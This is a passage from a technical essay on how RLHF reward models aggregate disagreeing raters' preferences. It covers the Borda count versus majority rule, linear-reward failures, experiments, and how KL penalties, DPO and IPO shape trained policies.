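*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* advises training for only one epoch, or one pass through the labels, because reward models overfit quickly. A single pass favours pooling because it uses each label before the network can memorise it. But the pass may end before the loss reaches its minimum. For the ten raters, the lowest loss possible with the Borda order is nearly the same as with the majority order, so a model that stops slightly short of the minimum could end with either order.

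When some pairs have more labels than others, the ranking can depend on when training stops, even if the model can fit each reward freely. The first training step ranks responses by wins minus losses, without correcting for the strength of their opponents. In the earlier example with responses w, x, y and z, stopping early puts y above x for both groups of raters. Full training puts x above y, which is right for group 1 but contradicts every weighted Borda count for group 2.

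### Connected but incomplete comparisons

The rewards can have a unique solution even if some pairs have no labels. If each labelled pair has labels in both directions, the labelled pairs only need to connect all the responses, directly or through others. The order of the rewards then depends on which pairs are missing. This table shows the fully trained rewards when the ten raters supply unlimited labels on the pairs listed.

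| Pairs with labels | Reward of a | Reward of b | Reward of c | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 1.03 | 1.17 | 0 | b, a, c |
| a–b and b–c | 2.60 | 2.20 | 0 | a, b, c |
| a–b and a–c | 0.41 | 0 | 0 | a, then b and c tied |
| a–c and b–c | 0.41 | 2.20 | 0 | b, a, c |

With only two pairs, the rewards fit both shares perfectly, so the training loss does not show that anything is wrong. In the second row, the reward model predicts from the chain a, b, c that 93 percent of raters prefer a to c, but only 60 percent do.

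Han and colleagues study how accurate the rewards are when the Bradley-Terry formula does describe the raters. They treat the data as an electrical circuit in which each comparison is a wire joining two responses. The main term in their bound on the error in one response's lead over another grows with the square root of the electrical resistance between the two, which is low when many short routes connect them. If each compared pair has the same number of labels, the resistance between a and c is three times as high when they are connected only through b as when all three pairs are compared, so this term is about 1.7 times as large.

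They also consider pairs chosen at random. Their bound guarantees that every lead becomes accurate as the number of responses n grows, if the average number of opponents per response grows faster than (log n)². In a dataset where each response appears in only one pair, that average stays at one, so the condition fails.

Some developers do fit free scores to connected comparisons. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses a penalised Bradley-Terry fit to score several attempts by an AI agent at the same software task. With eight attempts, it compares 20 of the 28 possible pairs, in rounds modelled on Swiss chess tournaments, which match players with similar results so far. If the attempts are matched the same way, their opponents depend on earlier judgments, and even a free fit need not give the Borda order.

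### How a linear reward can reverse a unanimous preference

When no comparisons are missing and the reward model can give each response any reward, a response that every rater prefers to another always gets the higher reward, because it has the higher Borda count. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, prove that this can fail when the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features. A developer who freezes a language model and trains only the final layer gets a reward of this kind.

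Their example starts with three responses and two features. Response x has features (2, 1), y has (1, 1) and z has (0, 0). Suppose that in a new group of ten raters, six give both features a weight of 1 and rank x > y > z. The other four give the first feature a weight of −1, ignore the second and rank z > y > x. Every pair therefore splits 60–40, and the best-fitting rewards are equally spaced, at about 0.54 for x, 0.27 for y and 0 for z. The only weights that produce these rewards are 0.27 on the first feature and 0 on the second.

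We now add a near-copy of z with features (−ε, 2ε), where ε is very small. The six raters value the copy at −ε + 2ε = ε, and the four also value it at ε, so all ten prefer it to z. (The printed proof gives the copy a smaller second feature, but the six would then rank it below z.) Ge and colleagues also add near-copies of x and y so that the comparisons among the original three keep their relative weight. If the copies are close enough, the best weights hardly change. The copy of z then gets a reward of about −0.27ε, which is below z's.

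Six of the ten raters rank all six responses in the same order, so a majority agrees with that order on every pair. Weights of 1 and 1 would give this ranking, but the fit also fails to produce it.

The unanimous pair has little influence because its two responses have nearly the same features. Its term in the balance equation is multiplied by the difference in features, which is tiny for this pair and large for the disputed pairs. A free reward model could raise the copy above z without affecting anything else. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, compare the situation to a limited budget. Disagreement limits the size of the weights because large weights would increase the loss, and the pairs that affect the loss most determine how the fit uses the limited weight available.

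They show that if something else limits the weights, even a single rater's comparisons can produce a wrong ranking. Suppose a rater gives two features weights of 0.5 and 1, and compares three responses with feature values (1, 0), (0, 0) and (−0.1, 0.1). The rater values them at 0.5, 0 and 0.05, so the third ranks above the second. If the model's weights start at zero, the first training step changes only the first weight, and the third response falls below the second. Long training corrects this, because the loss can approach zero only if all three pairs are in the right order. Early stopping or strong weight decay can leave the ranking wrong.

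### Ge and colleagues' alternative rule

Ge and colleagues prove that a linear reward fitted to the majority's choice on each pair reproduces the majority ranking whenever some linear reward can. But no rule that uses only majority results can also guarantee a ranking that keeps every preference all raters share. Their proof uses nine responses, one of which beats all the others by majority. Its features lie in the middle of the others' features, so no linear reward can rank it first. Whichever response ranks above it, the same majority results could have come from five raters who all prefer the majority winner to that response.

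Their solution is a rule called leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality, which starts from the ordinary Copeland scores. For first place, it chooses the highest-scoring response that some linear reward can put first without reversing any unanimous preference. It then fills second place the same way, keeping first place fixed, and so on. In the example with near-copies, the rule returns the six raters' ranking, with the copy of z above z.

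A computer can apply the rule by solving a set of linear programs, whose number grows with the square of the number of responses. Getting the data is harder, because the developer has to know which response the majority prefers on each pair and which preferences are unanimous, and one label per pair isn't enough to determine either. Ge and colleagues suggest estimating this by sampling, or inferring each rater's full ranking from a few answers. They call their results theoretical and don't claim to outperform existing methods. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents an algorithm that works with partial preferences and violates both requirements less often than the linear Bradley-Terry fit. Whether it can run efficiently with many responses is still an open question.

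### Larger reward models

A more flexible reward model does not remove the problem in principle. Hollender and Kraiczy extend the result on unanimity to polynomials of any fixed degree, and to neural networks with one hidden layer, a fixed width and bounded parameters. But they fix the type of model first and then construct responses on which it fails. The construction uses 8 responses for polynomials of degree 2 and 112 for degree 10. If the data were complete, a model flexible enough to give every response in the dataset any reward would rank unanimous pairs correctly.

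They also show that a developer can protect unanimous preferences by choosing which responses to compare. In an idealised setting, with some further assumptions, a linear reward agrees with unanimous preferences if the differences between compared responses are all the same size and point in every direction equally often. Even then, the reward can fail to match majority rankings.

More encouragingly, Sun and colleagues prove that a neural reward model's predicted probabilities become accurate as labels accumulate, even if each response appears in only one comparison. They assume that a single true reward function lies behind all the labels, that it varies smoothly with the features, and that training gets close to the lowest possible loss.

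The guarantee can be weak when there are many features. The bound on the error contains the factor n^(−k/(k+d)), where n is the number of labels, d is the number of features and k depends on how smooth and regular the true reward is. If k is 4 and d is 1,000, using a thousand times as many labels reduces this factor by less than 3 percent. Networks may learn much faster than the bound implies.

The assumption of a single true reward also excludes the ten raters, because no set of rewards can reproduce their three shares. Extending the Borda theorem to such raters would require a proof that a network trained on one label per pair approaches the minimum of the loss for the whole population of raters and prompts. The theorems of Sun and colleagues and of Han and colleagues do not prove this for such raters, since both assume that the Bradley-Terry formula is correct. With such a proof, the rewards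 for each prompt would follow the weighted Borda count, provided that one language model had written both responses in each pair and the network could represent the minimum of the loss.

Sun and colleagues also propose a method more directly related to the Borda count. They argue that a reward model only needs to put responses in the right order, so a developer could train an ordinary classifier to predict, from one response at a time, whether it won its comparison. If the classifier can give each response any score, its best prediction for a response is the fraction of comparisons that response won. For the ten raters' comparisons, the scores would be 0.41 for a, 0.62 for b and −1.10 for c, the log odds of winning 60, 65 and 25 percent of comparisons. With complete data, the classifier's scores always give the Borda order. The classifier still ranks responses by their win rates when the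 data is uneven, however strong or weak their opponents were.

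## What have experiments with trained models shown?

No theorem yet guarantees that a neural network trained on labels from people who disagree will learn the Borda order, so the evidence has to come from experiments. Two teams have trained models on simulated raters whose preferences make the Borda count and another rule give different results, and both teams' models followed the Borda count. Tests on real text are less conclusive because nobody calculated the Borda counts.

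### A hidden variable that matters only above 0.8

Siththaranjan and colleagues first tested their theorem on responses that are numbers between 0 and 1. A hidden variable, which can be thought of as the type of rater who supplied the label, takes one of two values with equal probability. A response x below 0.8 is worth x to both types. A response of 0.8 or more is worth 2x to one type and nothing to the other. The average utility is therefore x for every response, so ranking the responses by average utility would put them in order from 0 to 1.

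The Borda count gives a different order. For x below 0.8, the count is x + 0.1, because the response beats everything smaller and, half the time, beats the disputed responses, which make up a fifth of the total. From 0.8 upwards, it is x/2 + 0.05, because one type of rater ranks the response above everything smaller and the other type puts it at the bottom. The count rises to 0.9 just below x = 0.8, falls to 0.45 at x = 0.8, and then rises to only 0.55 at the top of the range. The response with the highest average utility therefore has the same Borda count as the response at x = 0.45.

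The learned rewards agreed closely with the Borda count but not with average utility. The evidence is a plot, with no numerical measure of the agreement. The test goes slightly beyond the theorem, which assumes a finite number of responses, but it hardly distinguishes the Borda count from majority rule. Every disputed response splits the raters evenly against every undisputed one. If such ties count as half a win, the Copeland rule, a form of majority rule, ranks the top response level with the one at 0.5, while the Borda count ranks it level with the one at 0.45. The two orders would look much the same on a plot.

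### Mixing helpfulness and harmlessness

The same team then trained reward models on text. HH-RLHF, a dataset that Anthropic released in 2022, contains conversations with two alternative final replies from an AI assistant. For half of the pairs, raters chose the more helpful and honest reply, and for the other half they chose the more harmless one. When a reward model is trained on all the labels, its input doesn't include the instruction the rater was following, so the instruction is the hidden variable.

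The original labels did not produce the intended conflict, because the reward model inferred from each prompt which standard applied and scored responses by that standard. Most prompts in the helpfulness half were ordinary requests, while most in the harmlessness half were attempts to provoke harmful behaviour. A network combines conflicting views into one compromise only when it cannot infer whose view is relevant. To create the conflict, the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data under the opposite instruction. When GPT-3.5 followed the same instruction as the human rater, the two agreed 63 percent of the time, about as often as Anthropic's researchers had agreed with the company's raters.

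The researchers fine-tuned Meta's language model Llama-2-7B on each set of labels separately and on both together. They tested the resulting models on 187 pairs of replies to jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. Each pair had one reply from ChatGPT and one from Claude, one of them safe and the other harmful.

| Training labels | Pairs in which the reward model prefers the harmful reply | Agreement with raters on helpfulness |
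|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

Siththaranjan and colleagues attribute the 25.1 percent to Borda-style aggregation, in which a reply's helpfulness can make up for its harm. The result fits the theorem but does not test it, because they calculated no Borda counts and almost any way of combining the two sets of labels would give a rate between 3.7 and 52.4 percent.

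The theorem doesn't make a clear prediction for these pairs. If every helpfulness label favours the harmful reply and every harmlessness label favours the safe one, the labels split evenly, and with only two replies the Borda count is a tie. With more replies, the order depends on how each of the two compares with all other possible replies, which nobody measured. The combined reward model also trained for only one pass through the data, so it may not have reached the minimum of the loss.

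### Predicting a distribution instead of one number

To detect hidden disagreement, the researchers proposed distributional preference learning, in which the reward model gives each response a range of possible values. In one version it outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the loss for a label that prefers a to b is

−log Φ((μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(σ(a)² + σ(b)²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is Thurstone's model with a separate spread for each response. A second version assigns probabilities to ten evenly spaced values. A wide spread suggests that something the reward model cannot see affects how raters judge the response.

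The statistic r² summarises this for a whole dataset. It is the variance of the means across responses divided by the sum of that variance and the average variance within a response. If the text explained every judgment, r² would be 1.

| Training labels | r², mean and spread | r², ten values |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both | 0.53 | 0.41 |

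Mixing the objectives lowers r² in both versions, as expected. The value itself is harder to interpret, because an r² of 0.53 came from mixed labels in one version and from a single objective in the other. To use r² as a warning of conflicting objectives, a developer would need to compare it with the r² from a similar dataset without the suspected conflict.

In the ten-rater example, no single reward per response can reproduce the shares of 60, 60 and 90 percent, but a model that also outputs a spread for each response can come close. If a's spread is twenty times as wide as those of b and c, the model can predict 58 percent for a over b, 62 percent for a over c and 90 percent for b over c. Ranking by mean then puts a first, as the majority would. A cautious developer who ranked the responses by a low percentile would put b first and a last. The high mean for a is still not evidence that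 its average utility is high, because these labels don't determine average utility.

Siththaranjan and colleagues used the first percentile in this way against jailbreaks. In the ten-value version, ranking replies by the first percentile instead of the mean cut the rate of preferring the harmful reply from 32.1 to 13.4 percent and left agreement on helpfulness unchanged at 66.2 percent. In the other version, the rate fell from 30.5 to 20.3 percent, and agreement fell by two points. When ranking by the mean, both versions preferred the harmful reply somewhat more often than the ordinary reward model, whose rate was 25.1 percent, so the improvement came from penalising disputed replies.

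### Three colours and a small language model

In the clearest test of Borda against majority rule, Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to name its favourite colour (*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*). Of every five simulated raters, two rank red over green over blue, and three rank blue over red over green. Blue is the first choice of 60 percent and the Condorcet winner, but red wins the Borda count with 7 points to blue's 6 and green's 2.

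For each of 2,048 labels, the researchers drew two colours and one rater at random, so each pair of colours received about 680 labels and the sampling met the theorem's conditions. They used copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, as the reward model and as the language model to be trained, and left out the KL penalty. After training, the language model answered "red" with probability close to 1.

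When the raters compared only red and blue, the same procedure produced blue, even though no rater's opinion of the two colors had changed. Adding green helps red because all five raters prefer red to green, while only three prefer blue to green.

This case is easier than the one with ten raters. Solving the balance equations for these shares gives rewards of 1.55 for red, 1.24 for blue and 0 for green. Putting blue level with or ahead of red raises the loss by at least about 0.005, roughly four times the margin for the ten raters. Random variation in a sample of 2,048 labels would almost never reverse the order.

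In a third run, the raters' preferences formed a cycle in which each colour was the first choice of a third of them. The colours then tie on Borda count, so the theorem predicts equal rewards. But the trained model gave one colour, green in the reported run, with a probability of 1. Maura-Rivero and colleagues attribute this to chance in training, which gives one colour a slightly higher reward. Without a KL penalty, reinforcement learning can raise that colour's probability to 1, however small the difference in reward.

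The experiments compared RLHF with a method designed to approximate a maximal lottery, a voting rule that assigns each option a probability and always picks a Condorcet winner if there is one. That method answered blue in the first two runs and gave each colour about a third of the time in the last. It had the advantage of reading the raters' percentages directly from the dataset, while RLHF had to learn a reward model from the labels. The learning rates and batch sizes also differed. These differences make it harder to say how much better the alternative is, but they don't affect the finding that RLHF chose the Borda winner over the majority's favourite.

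The experiment leaves out most of what makes real reward models complicated. It has one prompt, three one-word answers and raters who never contradict themselves, and the reward model can easily learn a separate score for each colour.

### Counting wins or fitting Bradley-Terry

In *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025) asked which method recovers a true ranking from fewer labels. They simulated 100 items, each with one true value, and raters who all shared these values but made random errors and sometimes declared a tie. They measured success by the correlation between estimated and true values.

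With about 550 comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, the Bradley-Terry fit did better than counting wins, because each of the 100 items was compared with only about eleven others and the fit corrects for how strong those others were. A full round robin, in which every item is compared once with every other, takes 4,950 comparisons, and counting wins then gave a correlation of about 0.96. With more comparisons, counting wins over repeated round robins still did better, and the Bradley-Terry fit to random pairs needed about 20,000 comparisons to match it.

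This result does not contradict the theorem that the two methods produce the same order from complete data, because Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos fitted Bradley-Terry only to random pairs and never to the round robin. Their comparison therefore mixes the effect of the estimator with that of the sampling. Their published algorithm also stops after 20 small gradient steps, which is probably too few to reach the minimum when labels are scarce. In addition, a correlation depends on the sizes of the scores as well as their order.

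The simulated raters all share one set of values, so the Borda and majority orders would be the same with unlimited labels. The simulation can test how efficiently a method uses labels, but not how a reward model resolves disagreement.

### Tests from 2026

More recent work is related to the question but doesn't answer it. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (Sana, Wu and Wells, 2026) compared a base language model with four versions trained on different selections or weightings of raters. GPT-5.2 ranked the five models' answers to each of 3,000 questions five times, giving 15,000 complete rankings. The Borda count and a Bradley-Terry fit gave the same order of models, both in this experiment and in two repeats with smaller models.

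These scores describe whole language models. Each model has its own freely fitted score and was compared equally often with every other model, so the two methods are almost mathematically guaranteed to agree. The Kemeny rule, which chooses the ranking that contradicts the fewest pairwise votes, gave the same order, so the data contained no conflict between Borda and the majority that could have distinguished the two methods.

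Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, fitted single-number rewards to pooled preferences from three real datasets, Jester (jokes), Sushi, and MT-Bench (chatbot answers). They measured how far the loss exceeds the lowest value possible for a model that knows every pairwise share. Part of this excess arises because the features cannot tell some responses apart, and the rest because no set of single scores fits the shares. Richer features reduced the first part and increased the second, and the total was often lowest with an intermediate number of features.

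However, a developer who looked only at the loss would hardly notice whether the reward model had ranked the top two responses, a and b. For the ten raters, the best possible rewards give a loss 0.048 above the ideal. A reward model that cannot distinguish a from b, and so gives them the same reward, has a loss 0.049 above the ideal.

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) uses the theorem to make a broader prediction, that RLHF can produce models that feel like "the safe average". That impression would be weak evidence that the loss computes a Borda count because, as the paper acknowledges, explicit safety training could also produce it.

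### The missing experiment

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that compares a trained model's rewards with Borda counts calculated from real responses with many labels each. The calculation from Pew surveys did not use a trained reward model. Public preference data rarely allow the comparison. *PrivacyAlign* (2026), for example, has two to six annotators per prompt but only two responses, so the Borda and majority orders cannot differ.

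A suitable dataset would have at least three responses to each prompt, with every pair labelled by many randomly drawn raters. Researchers could calculate the Borda and majority orders, find the prompts where they conflict, and check which order an ordinary reward model's scores match. They would also need a control, because a reward model might rank the Borda winner first for an unrelated reason, such as a general tendency to score longer answers higher. For this, they could train a second reward model on the majority's choice for each pair. If the labels determine the order, the second model should rank the majority's favourite first on the same prompts.

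The main obstacle is the number of raters needed. If a hundred people were drawn from a population with the same mix of preferences as the ten raters, and each ranked all three responses, b would beat a in the Borda count only about three quarters of the time. Researchers could concentrate on prompts where the gaps in Borda score are wider, or use language models to simulate raters with known preferences, as Procaccia and colleagues did for descriptions of Paris.

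Such experiments would also have to vary the number of labels per pair. With many labels on every pair, the experiment would test whether a network gets close enough to the minimum of the loss for the theorem to apply. With one label per pair across thousands of prompts, it would test whether the network pools different raters' views at all. Rewards on new prompts matter most in practice, because reinforcement learning uses the reward model to score responses that no rater has seen.

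## Does the language model trained on the reward end up choosing the Borda winner?

Even if the reward model ranks b first, the trained language model may not usually answer with b. Reinforcement learning turns rewards into probabilities that depend on the sizes of the rewards, which the Borda theorem doesn't determine, and on what the language model tended to write before this training.

### Training with and without a penalty

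Without a KL penalty, only the order of the rewards matters. The average reward is highest when the language model always gives the response with the highest reward, so with complete data it always chooses the Borda winner. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that if only 51 percent of raters prefer one of two responses, and the reward model captures this exactly, the trained language model gives that response every time. The same thing happened in the colour experiment of Maura-Rivero and colleagues, which also left out the penalty.

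With a penalty of strength β, training maximises

Σ over a of π(a) r(a) − β KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where π(a) is the trained model's probability of response a and π_ref(a) is the reference policy's. The best policy is

π*(a) = π_ref(a) e^(r(a)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, solve this formula for r(a) and substitute the result into the objective, which becomes β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*). The first term doesn't depend on π, and the divergence in the second is zero only when π equals π*. The result assumes that the language model can represent any set of probabilities and that training finds the optimum.

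For the ten raters, the rewards are 1.03 for a, 1.17 for b and 0 for c. If the reference policy gives each response a probability of one third and β is 1, the trained model answers a 40 percent of the time, b 46 percent and c 14 percent. The Borda winner, b, is the most common answer but makes up less than half of the answers. A random ballot, which draws one rater and adopts that rater's favourite, would give a 60 percent of the time, b 30 percent and c 10 percent.

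Lowering β to 0.1 raises the probability of b to 81 percent, and a β of about 0.03 raises it to 99 percent. Larger differences between rewards also concentrate probability on the top response. In the earlier example of near-unanimous raters, raising the top reward from 6 to 11 hardly changed that response's Borda count, but at β = 1 it multiplies the response's odds against any other by 148. A penalty on large rewards flattens the probabilities instead. With κ = 1, the trained model's probabilities for the ten raters' responses are 37, 39 and 24 percent.

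### Matching the raters' shares

With only two responses, a uniform reference and β = 1, the trained language model gives each response as often as raters prefer it. For example, if 60 percent of raters prefer a to b, a's reward exceeds b's by log(0.6/0.4). The model's odds of answering a rather than b are e to the power of that difference, or 0.6 to 0.4, so it answers a 60 percent of the time. A random ballot, which picks a rater at random and returns the response they prefer, gives the same probabilities.

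Xiao, Li and colleagues call a policy "preference matching" if it gives each response a probability proportional to e^r, where r is the response's reward. When such a policy gives one of two responses, it picks each as often as the reward model predicts raters would. With three responses, though, the reward model's predictions can be wrong. Among the ten raters, 60 percent prefer a to b, but the reward model predicts 46 percent. When the preference-matching policy answers either a or b, it therefore chooses a in 46 percent of cases.

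No other set of probabilities would match all three shares either. Xiao and colleagues proved in 2025 that a perfect match exists only when the shares follow the Bradley-Terry formula, and the ten raters' shares do not follow it.

For other cases, they propose a target called group preference matching. The developer divides the raters into groups so that each group's shares fit the formula, finds the matching probabilities for each group, and averages them, weighted by group size. If every rater is a separate group, all of each group's probability goes to that rater's favourite, and the average is the random ballot's 60, 30 and 10 percent. They show that standard reward models can miss this target.

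The choice of groups can also change the result, although they state that it makes no difference. The two raters from earlier rank b > a > c and c > a > b. As a single group they split evenly on every pair, so the matching probabilities are one third each. If each rater is a separate group, the probabilities are one half for b, one half for c and zero for a. The target is therefore well defined only once the groups are fixed.

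Xiao and colleagues suggest changing the weights in the loss so that the trained model matches the first-choice shares. The developer replaces the share of raters who prefer a to b with a's first choices divided by the first choices of a and b together, which requires asking raters for their favourites. These weights are the same as the shares in the earlier case where raters only chose a favourite, and the Bradley-Terry formula fits them exactly. With a uniform reference and β = 1, the trained model then answers a, b and c 60, 30 and 10 percent of the time.

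### The reference policy's influence

Real reference policies are not uniform. The trained policy's odds of a over b are the reference policy's odds multiplied by e^((r(a) − r(b))/β). Suppose there are only two responses and the reference policy writes a 20 percent of the time. If raters prefer a by 60 to 40, training on the fitted reward at β = 1 raises the probability of a only to 27 percent.

The Borda winner can therefore have the highest reward without being the trained model's most common answer. If the reference policy writes a three times as often as b, training on the ten raters' rewards makes b more common than a only when β is below about 0.13. Xiao and colleagues note that policy optimisation preserves the reward model's winner when β is small enough. The threshold depends on the reference policy and on the winner's lead in reward.

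If the reference policy also generates the responses that raters compare, it affects the rewards too. If it generates c 10 percent of the time and a and b 45 percent each, a gets the highest reward, as in the earlier table. At β = 1, the trained model then generates a 54 percent of the time, b 42 percent and c 4 percent.

Xiao, Li and colleagues call the reference policy's influence an algorithmic bias, and its extreme form "preference collapse". If the reference policy gives a response zero probability, no finite reward can make the trained model produce it. They sampled pairs of responses from Llama-2-7B and found that the reference policy often gave one of the two nearly all of their combined probability, while the reward model's predictions were more moderate. They suggest that length may be responsible. The probability of a text is the product of one factor per token (a word or part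 of a word), so it falls roughly exponentially with length.

One proposal is to replace the KL penalty with a bonus for entropy, a measure of how varied the answers are. The new objective is the average reward plus the average of −log π(a), and its optimum is exactly the preference matching policy. But without a reference policy, nothing keeps the language model from producing nonsense that the reward model never learned to score. In a test with the small model OPT-1.3B, this method raised perplexity, which is lower for more fluent text, to more than 2,300, compared with about 7 with the KL penalty.

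Their practical version applies the entropy bonus only to responses that the reference policy finds reasonably likely. On Llama-2-7B with β = 1, it reduced the average divergence between the language model's choices and the reward model's predictions from 2.23 to 1.57. The average answer also grew from 108 to 254 tokens. The improvement is in agreement with the reward model, not with the raters. For the ten raters, perfect preference matching would still give the three responses probabilities of 40, 46 and 14 percent.

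### Direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) can skip the separate reward model because it uses the formula for the best policy in reverse:

r(a) = β log(π(a)/π_ref(a)) + β log Z.

The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels from every lead. Substituting this expression into the Bradley-Terry loss for a label that prefers a to b gives the DPO loss,

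−log σ(β log(π(a)/π_ref(a)) − β log(π(b)/π_ref(b))).

The DPO loss is the Bradley-Terry loss with β log(π(a)/π_ref(a)) in place of the reward. If the language model can represent any set of probabilities, these implied rewards can take any values, up to an added constant that doesn't affect the loss. The minimum is therefore the same, and ranking answers by the ratio of trained to reference probability, π(a)/π_ref(a), gives the weighted Borda order. Gölz and colleagues show that DPO and RLHF produce the same policy when they use the same β.

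The Borda order applies to the ratios of the trained policy's probabilities to the reference policy's. When the reference is uniform, the probabilities themselves have the same order. With the reference policy that writes a three times as often as b, DPO at β = 1 raises b's probability by a larger factor, but a remains more common.

Stanford's textbook chapter on aggregation makes a stronger claim, that the ratio is proportional to the weighted Borda score. The ten raters show that this is wrong. With a uniform reference and β = 1, the comparison is:

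| Response | Scaled Borda count | Trained probability ÷ reference probability |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.57 | 1.19 |
| b | 0.60 | 1.38 |
| c | 0.33 | 0.43 |

The Borda count of b is 1.8 times that of c, but b's ratio is 3.2 times c's. Unscaled Borda points aren't proportional to the ratios either, since b's 13 points are 2.6 times c's 5. The ratios also change with β, while the Borda counts do not. At β = 0.1, b's ratio is more than 100,000 times c's. For these raters, a β of about 2 makes the ratios nearly proportional to the Borda counts, but no β makes them exactly proportional.

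The chapter's derivation ends with the balance between predicted and actual wins, which establishes only the order. Shirali and colleagues, who prove the result about order, say they know of no general closed-form solution for the ratios when raters disagree. The chapter also assumes that the Bradley-Terry model is correct, although the result about order doesn't require this.

### A method that does maximise the Borda count

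Identity preference optimization (IPO), a method that Azar and colleagues proposed in 2023, uses the weighted Borda count itself as the reward. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) describes it as ordinary RLHF in which a response's reward is the average probability that raters prefer it to a response from the reference policy. More generally, the opponents can come from any sampling distribution μ. Writing B_μ(a) for the weighted Borda count, the best policy is

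π(a) ∝ π_ref(a) e^(B_μ(a)/β).

Like DPO, IPO needs no separate reward model. For each label, it subtracts the other response's log ratio from the preferred response's, and penalises the squared difference between this lead and 1/(2β). This is the earlier least-squares fit to leads with its targets multiplied by 1/(2β), so the log ratios are B_μ(a)/β plus a constant, as in the formula above. The ratio itself is still not proportional to the Borda count, because the count appears in an exponent.

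*Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) recounts one reason for IPO. DPO removes the learned reward model, which helped restrain the language model, so the language model can end up giving the same answer every time. If all ten raters put c last, the DPO loss keeps falling as c's probability approaches zero, whatever β is. Under IPO, c's Borda count would be 1/6 and its probability would stay positive.

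The table compares the two methods for the ten raters as they are, with a uniform reference and equal sampling.

| β | RLHF or DPO: a | b | c | IPO: a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 46% | 14% | 35% | 37% | 28% |
| 0.1 | 19% | 81% | 0% | 40% | 56% | 4% |
| 0.01 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 3% | 97% | 0% |

Because scaled Borda counts lie between 0 and 1, IPO can multiply the odds between two responses by at most e^(1/β), which is about 2.7 at β = 1. The Bradley-Terry loss has no such limit. The change that multiplied a top response's odds by 148 under RLHF would raise them by less than 1 percent under IPO.

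### Training again on the model's own answers

Developers increasingly repeat the process, collecting new labels on the trained model's responses and sometimes making that model the next reference policy. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) studies IPO in this setting. No fixed sampling distribution makes IPO favour the Condorcet winner for every group of raters, but for any group that has a Condorcet winner, some distribution does. One way is to sample the Condorcet winner so often that nearly all comparisons are against it. This works because the Condorcet winner scores one half against itself, while every other response scores less than one half against it.

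Repeated training can shift the sampling in this direction. Suppose the ten raters label responses from the latest model in every round, that model also serves as the reference policy, and the developer uses IPO with β = 0.1. The three responses start out equally likely. After the first round, the probabilities are 40 percent for a, 56 percent for b and 4 percent for c. Response b led because of its comparisons with c, which is now rare. The second round therefore produces 62 percent for a and 37 percent for b, and the third produces 82 percent for a. The most likely response changes from the Borda winner to the majority's favourite, even though the raters' preferences stay the same.

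Ordinary RLHF would begin to shift in the same direction. After one round at β = 1, c makes up 14 percent of the answers, below the 25 percent needed for b to stay ahead. A new reward model trained on those answers would rank a first.

Chen and colleagues prove that the language model's answer probabilities can keep oscillating when raters' majority preferences form a cycle, and that the model can collapse onto a narrow set of answers when preferences are strongly consistent. They find similar behaviour in DPO. They also identify settings that guarantee convergence by limiting how much of the sampling comes from the current model and how much each round changes it.

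### When the reference policy rarely writes the winner

The KL penalty can also leave the trained model choosing between two responses whose reward ranking depends mainly on comparisons with a third that it almost never gives. Suppose the ten raters compare a, b and c equally often, but another language model wrote c and the reference policy almost never does. The reference policy writes a and b about half the time each. At β = 1, the trained model answers b 54 percent of the time and a 46 percent, even though six in ten raters prefer a to b, because b did better than a in the comparisons with c.

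Gölz and colleagues use this mechanism to prove that RLHF can do very badly by average utility. In their model, each response has a utility between 0 and 1 for each rater, and a rater prefers x to y with probability σ(k(u(x) − u(y))), where a larger k means more decisive choices. Their construction has a small minority who value only b and a large majority who like c best and a slightly. With k = 5 and a minority of 6 percent, the utilities are:

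| Response | Minority (6%) | Majority (94%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 0.2 | 0.19 |
| b | 1 | 0 | 0.06 |
| c | 0 | 1 | 0.94 |

Response a wins 4.7 percent of its comparisons with c, and b wins 6.6 percent because of the minority. In direct comparisons, 69 percent of raters prefer a to b. But if c makes up 98 percent of the sampling and a and b 1 percent each, the reward model ranks a and b by how often they beat c. It assigns rewards of −2.96 to a, −2.69 to b and 0 to c, and so predicts that 56 percent of raters prefer b to a.

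This would do no harm if the language model could answer c. Gölz and colleagues therefore choose a reference policy that gives c a tiny probability and splits the rest equally between a and b. They also replace the penalty with a limit of log 2 on the KL divergence, which is just enough to move all the probability from an even split to one of the two. They prove that a limit and a penalty are equivalent for suitable values. RLHF puts nearly all the probability on b, while the best policy within the limit puts nearly all of it on a, whose average utility is about three times b's.

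The gap grows exponentially with k. At k = 10, the full proof uses a minority of about one rater in 2,200, and a's average utility is about 220 times b's. But b then ranks above a only if c comes up more than 3,000 times as often as either a or b.

The construction also needs c to be extremely unlikely under the reference policy. In the example with k = 5, a penalty small enough to make b 99 times as likely as a also raises the odds of c enormously, because c has by far the highest reward. c stays rarer than one answer in a hundred only if the reference policy gives it a probability below about 10⁻²³. A whole category of answers is rarely that improbable, though a single long text easily can be.

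Gölz and colleagues stress that their proof relies on a large difference between the responses raters compare and those the reference policy generates. They leave open how badly RLHF can do when the reference policy generates both responses in each comparison. Datasets such as HelpSteer3-Preference contain responses from many language models, so the responses raters compare may not resemble the reference policy's.

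## What follows for raters if their preferences are combined by Borda count?

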